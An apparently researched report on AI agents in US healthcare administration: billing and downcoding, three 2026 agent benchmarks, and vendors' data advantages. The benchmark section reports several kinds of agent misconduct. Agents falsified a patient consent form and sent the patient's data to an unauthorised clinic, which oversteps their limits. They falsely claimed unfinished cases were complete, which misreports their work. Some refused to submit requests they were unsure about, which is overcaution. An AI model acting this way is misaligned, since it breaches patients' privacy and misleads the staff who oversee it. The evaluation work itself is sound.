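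Even perfectly accurate coding would raise spending if fees stayed the same. Insurers set those fees when many doctors were billing too little, so they now pay more for the same care, and patients pay part of the increase through their share of the bill and their premiums. One insurer at the Peterson workshop said the cost would explode "unless we bring prices down". Better records could mean more money for doctors with sicker patients, which might be fairer. In Medicare Advantage, insurers can gain from fuller coding too, because the government pays them more for members with more recorded diagnoses.

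### Insurers pay for a lower level

Some insurers now use software to downcode claims, which means paying for a less complex visit than the doctor billed. Cigna began doing this with some level 4 and 5 visits in October 2025. It lowers the code when the details in the claim do not seem to justify it (Pierce, 2025, *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*). The software can do this without the doctor's note, so a better note from an AI scribe may help only if the doctor contests the payment, which adds another round of paperwork. Aetna and Humana started or expanded similar programmes in 2025, according to Oncology Practice Management's *Downcoding in the Oncology Practice*.

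Cigna says its downcoding policy affects only about 1% of the doctors in its network, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*. Maryland's regulator investigated the state's five largest insurers and found only Cigna downcoding. In March 2026 it fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop downcoding automatically, according to Becker's ASC Review's *The payer moves quietly cutting reimbursements*. In Maryland, Cigna must now dispute a claim and ask for records instead. AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) describes a new Indiana law that forbids insurers to downcode based solely on an automated tool and lets doctors appeal downcoded claims in batches. These rules protect doctors from arbitrary cuts but also keep more staff involved in each dispute.

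Practices without scribes could lose the most. Federal data cited by the Peterson institute suggest that providers without these tools are more often small, rural or independent. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could miss the temporary rise in revenue and then face the lower fees that insurers set in response. Suppose half of an insurer's spending goes to practices that adopt scribes and bill 10% more, and the insurer then cuts all fees by 5%. It would pay the adopters about 4.5% more than before and the other practices 5% less, while its total spending would stay about the same. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening.

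The workshop's participants suggested lowering payments for level 4 and 5 visits only at practices whose billing jumps. That would spare a small clinic that never bought an AI scribe, but it would also penalise one whose new scribe had just begun to record patients' conditions accurately.

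## How well agents complete these tasks in tests

An AI agent saves money only if staff don't have to redo its work. Three benchmarks published in 2026 measured how often agents finish a case correctly in simulated work for doctors' offices, insurers and patients.

### How the tests work

*HealthAdminBench*, released in April by researchers at Stanford University and staff of the company Kinetic Systems, tests computer-use agents on a provider's office work. The team watched hospital staff for more than 100 hours, then built imitations of an EHR, two payer portals and a fax system and filled them with invented patients. Of the 135 tasks, 60 are on prior authorisation, 60 on denials and appeals, and 15 on equipment orders.

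*The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes an order for a feeding pump. The patient's chart contains the required evaluation, but the evaluation is more than six months old and no longer valid. The agent should stop and record why, but many agents carry on, and some try to fax the incomplete paperwork.

Each task consists of subtasks, such as finding the diagnosis code, attaching a document or recording the confirmation number, and an agent completes the task only if it passes every subtask. There are 1,698 subtasks in all, an average of between 12 and 13 per task. Ordinary software checks 1,177 of them, and a language model, GPT-5.4, grades the other 521, which involve free text. In a sample, GPT-5.4 agreed with 93% of human reviewers' judgements.

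Chen and colleagues released χ-Bench in May. It has 25 tasks each for providers' requests, payers' reviews and care management, in which a nurse contacts a patient and writes a care plan. Agents work in 20 simulated applications through structured connections rather than screens. They can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, software and medical policy, which clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine helped develop. Each agent attempts every task three times.

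*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, November 2, 2026) tests agents that act for patients. It turns 47 real cases into simulations, called worlds, with names and details changed. In one, a patient with both Medicare and Medicaid needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which programme pays, get a prescription and order the walker. It starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and must get everything else from insurers, clinics, suppliers and the patient within 150 actions.

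Software checks each of these actions as the agent takes it. To pass, the agent must reach every required outcome, have permission for each protected step, have evidence for each fact it uses and avoid prohibited actions.

| Test | Published | Agent's job | Best score for whole cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HealthAdminBench* | April 2026 | Provider's office work, through screens | 36.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
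| χ-Bench, by Chen and colleagues | May 2026 | Provider, payer and care manager, through structured connections | 28.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| BABA-Bench, by Vasudevan and colleagues | November 2026 | Patient's advocate, through calls, messages and forms | 52.5% (Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) |

The tests differ in tasks and scoring, and the newest one also included newer models, so the scores do not show that advocacy is easier than office work.

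### Why agents that get most steps right finish few cases

The best agent in *HealthAdminBench* was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's computer-use software. It passed 78.4% of subtasks but finished 36.3% of tasks. GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's equivalent passed more subtasks (82.8%) but finished fewer tasks (26.7%).

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent had an 82.8% chance of passing each subtask, independently of the others, its chance of passing 12.6 in a row would be about 9% (0.828^12.6). For Claude's 78.4%, it would be about 5%. To finish nine tasks in ten, an agent would need to pass about 99.2% of subtasks.

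Both agents did much better than this calculation predicts because their mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks. For example, an agent that misses a document early on is likely to fail the later steps that depend on it. If all tasks were the same length, Claude would have missed about four subtasks in each task it failed, and GPT-5.4 about three. GPT-5.4 made fewer mistakes in total but spread them over more tasks, so it completed fewer tasks.

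Some missed subtasks would do no harm in a real office. The instructions for prior authorisation tasks show that agents get credit for opening particular tabs in the chart, which no insurer would check. The score for whole tasks therefore probably understates how often an agent's request would have been good enough. But staff would still have to work out which requests were good enough, which could use up much of the time the agent saved.

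Completion rates also varied widely by type of task. Claude finished 73.3% of equipment orders, 38.3% of prior authorisation tasks and 25.0% of denials and appeals. There were only 15 equipment orders, and they were simpler, with shorter sequences of actions and little need for clinical reasoning.

An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt at the same case. In χ-Bench, GPT-5.5 passed 30.7% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 9.3% all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, passing 18.7% of tasks all three times.

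Failed attempts cost little to run. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $6.47 per attempt, which comes to about $23 per success. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, passed 18.7% of attempts at $0.27 each, or about $1.44 per success. The main expense would probably be staff time spent finding and repairing failures.

### Where agents go wrong

In *HealthAdminBench*, Claude completed 96.5% of the subtasks that involved finding information and 92.3% of those that involved moving documents between systems. It did worse at writing notes (74.3%), at final actions such as submitting a form (70.7%) and at clinical reasoning, such as noticing that a diagnosis doesn't match a procedure (61.3%).

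Handler calls document handling one of the biggest trouble spots. This was true mainly of agents running in the Stanford team's own software, where the same Claude model passed only 49.3% of document subtasks. These agents often avoided downloading and uploading files, and forgot facts they hadn't written in the notepad provided. They also rarely went back to the chart when a payer's portal asked for something they had not collected.

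Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed attempts by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong medical or procedural judgement | 35.4% |
| Never took a required final action | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, looped, closed the case early or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Broke a policy, mostly by misreading its text | 13.2% |
| Misused a tool | 10.7% |
| Fault in the test software | 1.0% |
| Invented facts | 0.8% |

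The agent rarely invented facts. More often, it had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it. That is harder for a supervisor to catch, because checking each fact against the chart would not reveal the mistake.

In BABA-Bench, agents often got patients what they needed but broke a rule in the process. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but did so while following procedure in only 52.5%. Across all 14 models, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs and broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921.

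Most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. In one task, for example, a patient wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio Medicaid. Agents reached every required outcome in 16 runs, but in all 16 they made a false entry on the form authorising contact with the patient's doctor. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 ticked a box stating that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, though it had never discussed this with him. It then sent his date of birth and member number to a wheelchair clinic he had not authorised, and told the clinic that he had authorised it.

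Vasudevan and colleagues found that when the same model handled the same case with and without a violation, the run with the violation was six steps longer on average, so agents were not breaking rules to save time. In 68% of the cases where a model missed a permission at least once, it missed one in at least two of its three runs. Running an agent twice and comparing the results would therefore miss many of these errors.

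Agents also stopped too soon. Of the 1,053 runs that fell short of the required outcomes, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 21% reached the limit on actions. Reviewers found 717 final reports in which the agent clearly claimed the case was complete, and 32% of those claims were false. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's 30%. These figures are approximate because the first two reviewers often disagreed about what the agent had claimed. Still, they are another reason to ask the agent for proof, such as the payer's case number.

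### Long queues and opposing agents

The scores so far come from agents handling one case at a time. Chen and colleagues also gave two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a queue of 25 cases in a single session, and the agents' average success rate fell to 3.8%. Neither agent submitted any prior authorisation requests, but they still passed 8% of the prior authorisation tasks, presumably those that didn't require a request.

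The agents started many cases and left most unfinished, typically with 21 open at once. Claude could work with far more text than GPT-5.5 but finished about as few cases, so the limit on text does not seem to explain the unfinished cases. An office could avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for each case.

The team then tested GPT-5.5 on 23 prior authorisation tasks, with one agent acting for the provider and another for the payer. No case passed, whereas GPT-5.5 had passed 30.4% of the same tasks when it played only the provider.

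A case counted as a success only if both sides did everything right, so the pass rate was bound to fall. GPT-5.5 had passed 32.0% of payer reviews in the main test. If the two sides' errors were unrelated, about 10% of the cases, or two out of 23, would have passed. None did, which is not much worse. The causes of failure are more worrying. Eighteen cases never got a finished decision from the payer's medical director, and in the five cases that called for a peer-to-peer review, nobody requested one.

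This suggests that two agents won't reliably correct each other's mistakes. Some requests could still go through if both sides used agents, because real payers have clinicians to make the medical decisions, and a request can succeed without flawless paperwork on both sides.

### How much it helps to know the rules or the route

All three teams tested how knowing more or less about the work affects an agent. They tested different kinds of knowledge, which matters for whether a firm that has seen many cases gains a lasting advantage.

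| Test | What the agent gained or lost | Kind of knowledge | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HealthAdminBench* | Gained training on 100 solved tasks | How to work in these four systems | 17.1% to 40.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, payer reviews | Lost the handbook's chapters on procedure | How a payer processes a case | 32.0% to 17.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, payer reviews | Lost the medical library | Medical policies and drug criteria | Little change |
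| Vasudevan and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gained a verified route | The steps that solve one particular case | 29.8% to 91.5% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.2 | Gained a verified route | The steps that solve one particular case | 44.0% to 97.2% |

In χ-Bench, GPT-5.5's success rate on payer reviews nearly halved without the chapters on the payer's procedures, but removing the medical library made little difference. The model may have learned much of the library's material in training, or found what it needed in the simulated applications. Real payers' criteria may be harder to guess, and the experiment used only one model and 25 payer tasks.

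On requests from providers, by contrast, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with neither part of the handbook than with just one. With one part, it kept checking and refused to submit requests it was unsure about, whereas with neither it submitted them, and they often passed. The test may have penalised caution that would be useful in a real office, where a bad request means delay for the patient. Giving the agent worked examples didn't consistently help either.

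In *HealthAdminBench*, general guidance on using the portals improved agents' scores. But the guidance for prior authorisation tasks also marked the steps that the test would score, which may explain part of the improvement. Explicit task-specific instructions raised success above 90%, according to a leaderboard for the benchmark. *HealthAdminBench* used these instructions only to check that agents could complete the tasks, and left the results out of its main scores.

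The team also used the explicit instructions to generate 100 solved tasks, and trained a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, on them. On 35 tasks it had not seen, the trained model finished 14, compared with six before training and nine for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain from training was statistically significant, but the lead over Claude was not. The experiment shows that a small model can learn one office's software from 100 solved tasks. Because the 35 test tasks used the same four systems as the training tasks, it did not test whether the model could use an unfamiliar insurer's portal.

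The verified routes in BABA-Bench gave the agent much more specific help than a rulebook would. Each was a complete plan for one case, and software had confirmed that it reached every required outcome without breaking a rule. The improvement shows that both models could carry out a good plan but struggled to find one. The size of the improvement probably overstates what experience would bring, because a firm that had handled a thousand walker orders would know the usual route but not necessarily the right one for the next patient.

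General rules helped much less. Every agent in BABA-Bench could read a guide on when to get consent, and agents read it in 76% of runs. They broke a permission rule in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of runs in which they had not read it. Agents chose whether to read the guide, so the guide may not have caused the difference. In the scooter case, the agent asked for consent but failed to see that the consent covered only one office.

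### Scores for newer models

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026, appear to have no published scores on any of these three tests. On the *HealthAdminBench* leaderboard, last updated on June 12, 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 share the highest score, 51.9%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 47.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2%.

Anthropic produced those four scores itself and warned that they are not directly comparable with the April results. It used its own version of the test, gave the agents a file of instructions for each portal, and ran each model only once. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the free text, including its own. Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same generation as Opus 4.6, beat the 36.3% that Opus 4.6 had scored in April, so much of the apparent progress probably came from the set-up. In the April paper, Opus 4.6's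 score rose from 14.8% to 51.9% in the Stanford team's software when it received a labelled list of everything on the page instead of a screenshot, but real portals rarely provide such clean labels.

BABA-Bench gives better evidence of progress because every model ran in the same software. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February, passed 14.2% of runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August, passed 29.8%, even though it belongs to Google's smaller, cheaper line. The newest models could therefore score considerably higher than the published results.

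On other kinds of work, newer models still score much higher on partial credit than on full completion. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer work, but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria in a set of legal tasks but met all of them in only 23.6% of the tasks. Those tasks typically had 56 criteria each, so even a very accurate model would rarely meet every one.

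### Who built the tests and what they leave out

Companies with an interest in healthcare agents helped to build all three tests. Five of the people who built HealthAdminBench work for Kinetic Systems, although the paper says they volunteered their time. χ-Bench lists Actava AI employees first among its authors. BABA-Bench has three authors, all of whom work for Baba, and its cases came from a care-advocacy platform.

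Low scores for general-purpose models can help such companies sell specialised products. WBOC published a press release for χ-Bench headlined *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*. Universities and health systems also took part, and the HealthAdminBench and χ-Bench teams released their tests, so others can check the results.

In χ-Bench, Claude drafted the case materials and graded the written work, and a Claude model scored highest. When Chen and colleagues had GLM-5.2 regrade the results, the Claude model's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%. The ranking at the top is therefore uncertain, but agents failed more than 70% of tasks under both graders.

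HealthAdminBench's simulated portals also leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. They have no security puzzles, two-step logins or session timeouts, and their forms and policies never change. *Beyond the Agent*, by engineers at Silna Health, which builds agents for insurers' portals, describes further obstacles. Some portals do not allow several sessions at once, so agents have to queue. Others have date pickers and input fields that can silently record the wrong value. Silna uses a computer-use agent for these because ordinary browser automation can fail without reporting an error.

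None of the tests includes voice calls (the calls in BABA-Bench take place in text), the unwritten habits of individual reviewers, or an insurer that saves money when a request fails. These gaps probably make the tests easier than real work. But benchmarks also count cases as failed for mistakes that real staff could notice and fix later.

The biggest gap in these tests is the lack of a human comparison. Vasudevan and colleagues had the real advocates' routes but did not grade them, and Chen and colleagues have yet to run a strong human baseline on all their tasks. Office staff also misread policies, forget attachments and share information they shouldn't. Unless staff are scored by the same strict rules, an employer can't tell whether an agent that completes half its cases is worse than the people now doing the work.

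## Why seeing the whole process could give a firm a lasting advantage

In the benchmarks, agents did much better when they knew how a payer processes cases or which route solved a case. Firms pick up that kind of knowledge by handling cases, so the firm that handles the most, and sees how each one ends, might pull ahead of its rivals. The full argument has five steps:

1. Some of a payer's rules appear in no document, so outsiders can learn them only from outcomes.
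2. Only a firm that sees both the request and its result can learn them.
3. Every payer and portal needs its own connection, and a large firm can spread the cost over more cases.
4. Customers find it hard to leave a vendor whose software runs their daily work.
5. The first firm to see the whole process therefore attracts more customers, learns more from their cases and stays ahead.

People who sell or invest in these products often make parts of this argument. Axios reports that health start-ups are collecting specialist data as a "moat", or lasting defence, against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trey Holterman, Tennr's chief executive, gives an example in *Making healthcare move faster*, an interview with Foundation Capital, one of Tennr's investors. The insurance written on a referral is often wrong, so Tennr works out the real payer from the patient's region and other cover. "That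 data is not getting read back into OpenAI's models," he says. Tennr collects such knowledge "across hundreds of providers". *Health tech startup Tennr raises $101 million at $605 million valuation* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that he also credited the performance of Tennr's model to "a proprietary data set that we've accumulated".

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led early funding rounds for Tennr and for Prosper AI, whose voice agents handle clinics' phone calls. *Investing in Tennr* (Shen, Yang and Rughani, 2024) praises Tennr's ability to run "end-to-end workflows". *Investing in Prosper AI* (Rughani and Rhee, 2026) stresses Prosper's "sticky deployments" and the "combinatorial complexity" of large specialist practices, which may deal with more than 1,000 combinations of insurance plans. Andreessen Horowitz profits if customers and other investors believe that seeing the whole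 process gives a vendor a lasting advantage, and neither article gives figures showing that a vendor with more data wins more approvals.

### Rules that appear only in outcomes

There is good evidence that payers have rules outsiders cannot read. eviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews requests for more than 100 insurers. Its software estimates each request's chance of approval, approves requests that score above a cut-off and sends the rest to nurses and doctors for review. Former employees told ProPublica, which investigated the company with Capitol Forum, that eviCore could raise the cut-off, for instance from 75% to 95%, when it wanted more refusals. Cigna says eviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and eviCore says it does not interpret its guidelines differently for different clients. Even if both statements are true, a doctor's office could read every guideline and still not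 know the cut-off.

Public statistics don't reveal such rules either. The federal government now requires insurers to publish their refusal rates, but KFF points out that these combine all medical services and give no reasons. Insurers in the federal insurance marketplace do report some reasons for denied claims, but KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that the most common was "Other", at 36%. Only 5% of the denials were for lack of medical necessity.

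It is less clear that a firm must see the whole process to learn hidden rules, because many of them concern only one stage. Candid Health, which runs billing for doctors, has trained a rules engine on how more than 1,000 payers want claims filled in, according to Fortune's *Candid Health raises $120 million to take on America's $280 billion medical* (2026). Software can also find some rules by trial and error, without a history of old cases. Stedi, which connects providers with payers, has an agent that retries failed eligibility checks with different details. It makes about seven checks per attempt and fixes 28% of the failures, or 63% at UnitedHealthcare. This method wouldn't work for prior authorisation, because an office can't send an insurer seven versions of a request to see which one passes.

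Seeing both the authorisation request and the later payment decision is most useful when a mistake in the request causes trouble only after treatment. *AI That Pays* (Wan, 2025) describes the work of Ensemble Health Partners, which manages billing for hundreds of hospitals and employs Wan as head of AI. In his example, the original authorisation leaves out a procedure, and the payer later denies payment. A firm that has linked old requests to later denials may notice that certain procedures usually need another one listed with them, and warn staff before they send the request.

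Of the requests flagged by Ensemble's model, which uses these linked records, 60% led to denials, compared with 25% of those flagged by fixed rules. Wan did not describe the sample or report how many denials each method missed. The two methods also used different types of software, so a model that saw only the requests might have beaten the fixed rules too. Wan added that most denials came from technical problems such as registration errors and missing data, which software can often catch without knowing what happened to earlier payments.

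Payment outcomes also arrive slowly. In one case Wan described, the payer denied a claim four times and the hospital was paid 200 days after the procedure. Insurers typically answer a prior authorisation request in about a day. A firm that follows only authorisation requests and answers can therefore notice a new rule months before a firm that waits for payments, though it will miss problems that appear only in the claim.

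### Who sees which stages

Several kinds of firm could try to put the whole picture together, and each has a different gap:

| Firm | Chart and order | Request and answer | Payer's internal review | Claim and payment | Whose cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral start-up, such as Tennr | Documents that offices send it | Yes, if it handles the request | No | Expected cost, but rarely the final payment | Its customers' patients, across payers |
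| Billing company, such as Ensemble | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Its customers' patients, across payers |
| EHR vendor | Yes | Often | No | Yes, if the provider uses its billing software | Its customers' patients, across payers |
| Clearinghouse | Only documents attached to a transaction | Only those sent through it | No | Yes | Many providers and payers |
| Insurer that owns clinics | Its own clinics' charts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own members, and other insurers' patients at its clinics |
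| AI laboratory, such as OpenAI | What a customer's agent reads | What the agent sends and receives | Only if the payer uses its agents | Only if the agent handles claims | Each customer's, usually kept apart |

An insurer that owns clinics sees the most of each case, but mainly for its own members. A billing company sees less of each case but covers many payers, so it is better placed to learn how payers differ. AI laboratories have very widely used products but may learn little from them about payers' rules. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, points out that OpenAI and others already offer business customers separate models whose data does not reach the general model.

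Tennr's history suggests that covering more stages can be a mistake for a young company. Holterman told Foundation Capital that Tennr once took on billing and payment work because customers asked for it. The team couldn't keep up, so it dropped everything but referrals, and annual revenue fell from about $1 million to $200,000. By June 2025, revenue was above $10 million. Tennr is now starting to see more of the process again. Its network shows specialists which referrals need more documents and shows patients what they can expect to pay, according to HIT Consultant (2025).

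### How much more would a larger firm know?

A simple model with assumed numbers shows how much size might matter. Suppose there are 500,000 combinations of payer, plan, service and patient type, each with its own rule. The most common 5% (25,000) account for 80% of requests, and the other 475,000 account for the rest. Requests arrive at random, and a firm has to see five outcomes for a combination to learn its rule.

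A firm that handles 1 million requests a year sees each common combination an average of 32 times, so it learns practically all the rules for those combinations. It sees each rare combination an average of only 0.42 times, so it learns almost none of their rules. By the end of the year it knows the rules for about 80% of its requests.

A firm with 10 million requests sees each rare combination 4.2 times on average, which gives it a 41% chance of seeing any given one at least five times. The firm therefore knows the rules for all the common requests and 41% of the rare ones, or about 88% of its requests.

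Ten times as much data therefore adds eight percentage points. Early data help far more, since a newcomer can learn 97% of the common rules from only about 310,000 requests, which is enough to cover 78% of its work. If the AMA's figure of 39 requests per doctor per week is right, 500 doctors send about a million requests a year. Ten million requests is about a fifth of all the decisions that Medicare Advantage insurers made in 2024, by KFF's count.

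A small firm can also specialise. If its million requests are confined to a tenth of the combinations, it sees each combination as often as a firm with ten million requests spread over all of them, so it too would know the rules for 88% of its requests. This may be one reason start-ups such as Tennr began with particular kinds of specialist practice.

Changing one assumption at a time can alter the gap a great deal:

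| Assumption | Knows rules for: firm with 1 million requests a year | Knows rules for: firm with 10 million requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original: rules last a year, five outcomes teach a rule | 80% | 88% |
| Rules last two years | 80% | 98% |
| Rules last three months | 72% | 80% |
| Rules last one month | 11% | 80% |
| One outcome is enough to teach a rule | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| A firm needs 20 outcomes to learn a rule | 79% | 80% |
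| Software can read 60% of the rules in published documents | 92% | 95% |

The table assumes that all the rules change at once and that old outcomes then become useless. It shows what each firm knows just before the next change, when it knows the most. If rules change every month, the smaller firm sees each common combination fewer than three times before the next change, while the larger one sees it 27 times.

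Frequent changes therefore remove the benefit of starting early but increase the benefit of being large. A firm that had handled a million requests a year for a decade would know no more after a change than one of the same size that had just opened. In practice, rules don't all change together, and some changes are easy to spot. Insurers have cut their prior authorisation requirements by 11% since their June 2025 pledge, according to AJMC (2026). An office can see from a published list that a service no longer needs approval, but a change to eviCore's cut-off would be much harder to notice.

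Five outcomes may also be too few to learn a rule. Medicare Advantage insurers refuse only 7.7% of requests, so about two-thirds of the time all five would be approvals, which would show that ordinary requests pass but not what the insurer would refuse. If learning a rule takes 20 outcomes, even the larger firm learns almost none of the rare rules in a year, and its advantage nearly disappears.

Better AI could widen or narrow the gap between a larger and a smaller firm. The larger firm gains more if models learn to infer a rule from a single case, because it has seen at least one case of nearly every combination. Improvements in reading published policies would help the smaller firm more, since both firms can read the same documents. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the payer's internal procedures helped a model far more than the medical policies did, which suggests any lasting advantage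 is more likely to come from knowing how payers work than from knowing their medical criteria.

### When data protects the leader

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give a general model of this kind of competition. A leader and a newcomer compete on price in every period, and all customers go to whichever makes the better offer. Each product has a basic value, plus extra value that grows as the firm learns from past customers, until there is nothing left to learn.

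The newcomer wins only if its product's basic value exceeds the leader's by at least Δ, which measures the leader's advantage from data:

Δ = (1 − δ) × [(L₀ − E₀) + δ(L₁ − E₁) + δ²(L₂ − E₂) + …]

L₀ is the value of what the leader has learned so far, and L₁ is what that value would be after the leader won one more period. E₀ and E₁ are the corresponding values for the newcomer. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight firms give to the next period relative to this one. How much each firm could still learn therefore matters, as well as how much it knows today.

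In the example above, suppose the rules never change, the winner handles 10 million requests a year, and next year counts for 90% as much as this year. The leader has three years of data and knows practically all the rules, while the newcomer knows none. Δ is then about 11 percentage points, so the newcomer would need another advantage that customers valued as much as knowing the rules for an extra 11% of their requests. The gap is that small because the newcomer would know 88% of the rules after a year of winning. If it could read 60% of the rules in published documents on its first day, Δ would fall to between four and five points.

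But the newcomer would have to get through that first year, probably by selling below cost. Firms in the model will do this if they expect to earn the money back later. Real start-ups pay for it with investors' money, and Candid has raised more than $219 million. The model also assumes that customers know exactly how good each product is and all choose the same one. Hospitals choose more slowly and with less certainty, which would help a leader keep customers.

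In this model, a firm that wins once wins in every later period, and more easily each time, which fits the idea of a leader who cannot be caught. But a firm with less data can still win at the start if it learns faster or has more to learn. A billing company that sees payments might eventually learn rules that a referral start-up never could, so it could overtake the start-up even if it entered later.

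*Is knowledge power?*, a later article by Hagiu and Wright, lists reasons why data often protects a leader less than people expect. The value of more data may level off, as it does here once a firm knows the common rules. Smart thermostats, for example, learn a household's preferences quickly, so the first company to sell them soon faced strong competitors. Data can also go out of date, and rivals may be able to copy the improvements that data makes possible or find similar data elsewhere.

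Rare cases can make the last few percentage points of accuracy unusually valuable. A driver-assistance system that is right 99% of the time may be much less useful than one that is right 99.99% of the time, because the errors can kill. Paperwork errors usually do less harm, since staff can often correct and resubmit a request. But an office can't let an agent work alone unless it gets almost everything right, so a firm that covered 98% of requests might save much more staff time than one that covered 88%.

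Rivals can copy some of what a leading firm learns. For example, any customer can show another vendor a checklist that includes an insurer's request for a recent tuberculosis test. A model's predictions of which requests will fail are harder to copy, because customers see the warnings but not how the model produced them.

Customers also have similar data of their own. A hospital has its past requests, the payers' answers and its payments, so a newcomer that signs up a group of 500 doctors and gets a year of their records starts with about a million outcomes. The records may be messy, and many may be faxes, but language models are now quite good at turning such documents into usable data. Hagiu argued in a 2024 talk that, in general, a firm can buy data more easily than it can win users.

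### Connections, contracts and the cost of leaving

If each connection to a payer cost $10,000 a year to maintain, connecting to 1,000 payers would add $10 to the cost of each request for a firm handling a million requests a year, but only $1 for a firm handling ten million. A provider spends about $20 to $30 on each submission, so the difference would matter if every firm had to build its own connections.

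Firms can rent many of these connections instead. Stedi (2026) describes an agent company, Substrate, that uses Stedi's connections, its clients' own clearinghouses and agents that work through payers' websites. Substrate also plans to add AI phone calls. A new firm can therefore start without 1,000 connections of its own and pay for each transaction as it grows. Computer-use agents reduce the cost further because they need only a login, although someone still has to check their work when a website changes. OECD (2025) similarly suggests that AI in general may reduce the size a firm needs to be efficient, but that access to data could still hold newcomers back.

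Stedi entered an old business late. In March 2026, two years after announcing its clearinghouse, it said it was processing more than a billion claims and eligibility transactions a year, and that its number of paying customers had grown sixfold in the past year. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare probably helped by making providers want a second supplier, so other newcomers may find it harder. New companies are also entering other parts of the market. Healthcare Innovation's *AI Startups Continue to Target Inefficient Administrative Processes* reports that Silna Health has raised $27 million for software that checks documents against payers' requirements before an office sends them. Investors may be funding these companies because they expect a few of them to become hard to dislodge.

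Healthcare sales are slow, and Holterman said one took Tennr 17 months. A slow purchase makes a hospital less likely to switch soon afterwards, but it also slows the first firm's growth and gives rivals time to enter the market. Prosper partly avoids this delay by selling through EHR and billing vendors, according to Rughani and Rhee. Those vendors then have some control over Prosper's customers and could offer them a competing product.

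Software can also become harder to leave as it learns about a particular customer. An agent might learn that one rheumatologist always records earlier drugs at the bottom of a note, or that one clinic scans both sides of the insurance card. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning, as opposed to across-user learning, in which one customer's data improves the product for everyone. Within-user learning makes existing customers less likely to leave but doesn't help the firm win new ones, and a firm with both kinds of learning is the hardest to challenge.

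In their model, all else being equal, the leader earns less from within-user learning than from across-user learning, because customers who expect to be locked in demand a lower price at the start. Customers who do not think ahead lose the protection of that lower price. A hospital could protect itself by negotiating later prices in the first contract and requiring the vendor to hand over the hospital's records when the hospital leaves.

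Many providers will use several vendors. A practice might use Tennr for referrals, Candid for billing and an agent inside its EHR for prior authorisation requests, so no single vendor would see the whole process. It could also divide its requests between two vendors and compare how often insurers refuse them. That would be easiest for a large group, since a small practice has too few cases to tell whether one vendor is better or the difference is due to chance.

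Privacy contracts can reduce a large firm's advantage further. Suppose a firm handles 10 million requests for 100 equal-sized customers but may not combine their data. If each customer's requests covered the same range of combinations, the firm would know the rules for only about 18% of those combinations after a year, compared with 88% if it could combine the data. A real hospital deals with fewer payers and services, so the 18% figure would be higher in practice, but the firm would still lose much of the benefit of its size.

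Tennr removes identifying details from patient records to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This allows some pooling of data, but one common method of removing those details also removes exact dates, which the software needs to learn a rule such as "a tuberculosis test in the past six months". A firm could keep the time between events instead, or store only the rule it had learned, if its contracts allowed that. eviCore faces a related constraint because it works for competing insurers and prevents them from seeing one another's data.

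### First, large or powerful

The firm that starts first gains the most if rules stay the same for years, outcomes are hard to obtain and rivals cannot see what it has learned. But payers' rules often change, and hospitals keep their own records. Suppose two firms in the model each handle a million requests a year, and one started three years before the other. When the later firm finishes its first year, the share of requests whose rules the earlier firm knows is only about 0.6 percentage points higher, even if the rules never change. The gap then widens slowly but never exceeds about five points. A head start helps more if the firm grows large while its rivals are still small, but then its size protects it, rather than the head start itself.

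A large firm gains more because it learns rare rules and notices changes sooner. But size alone does not give it market power, which is the ability to keep prices higher or quality lower than competition would allow. Its customers can still leave if a smaller firm does the job nearly as well for less.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, the leader can charge extra only for its advantage over the next-best firm, so customers get no more value than that rival could offer them. In the example, the larger firm knows the rules for eight percentage points more of the requests. If each of these saves the provider a second submission costing $25, the firm could charge about $2 more per request before its customers would do better elsewhere. It could charge more if a missed rule also cost the provider its fee for the treatment. If several firms knew the same rules, competition would push the extra charge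 towards zero.

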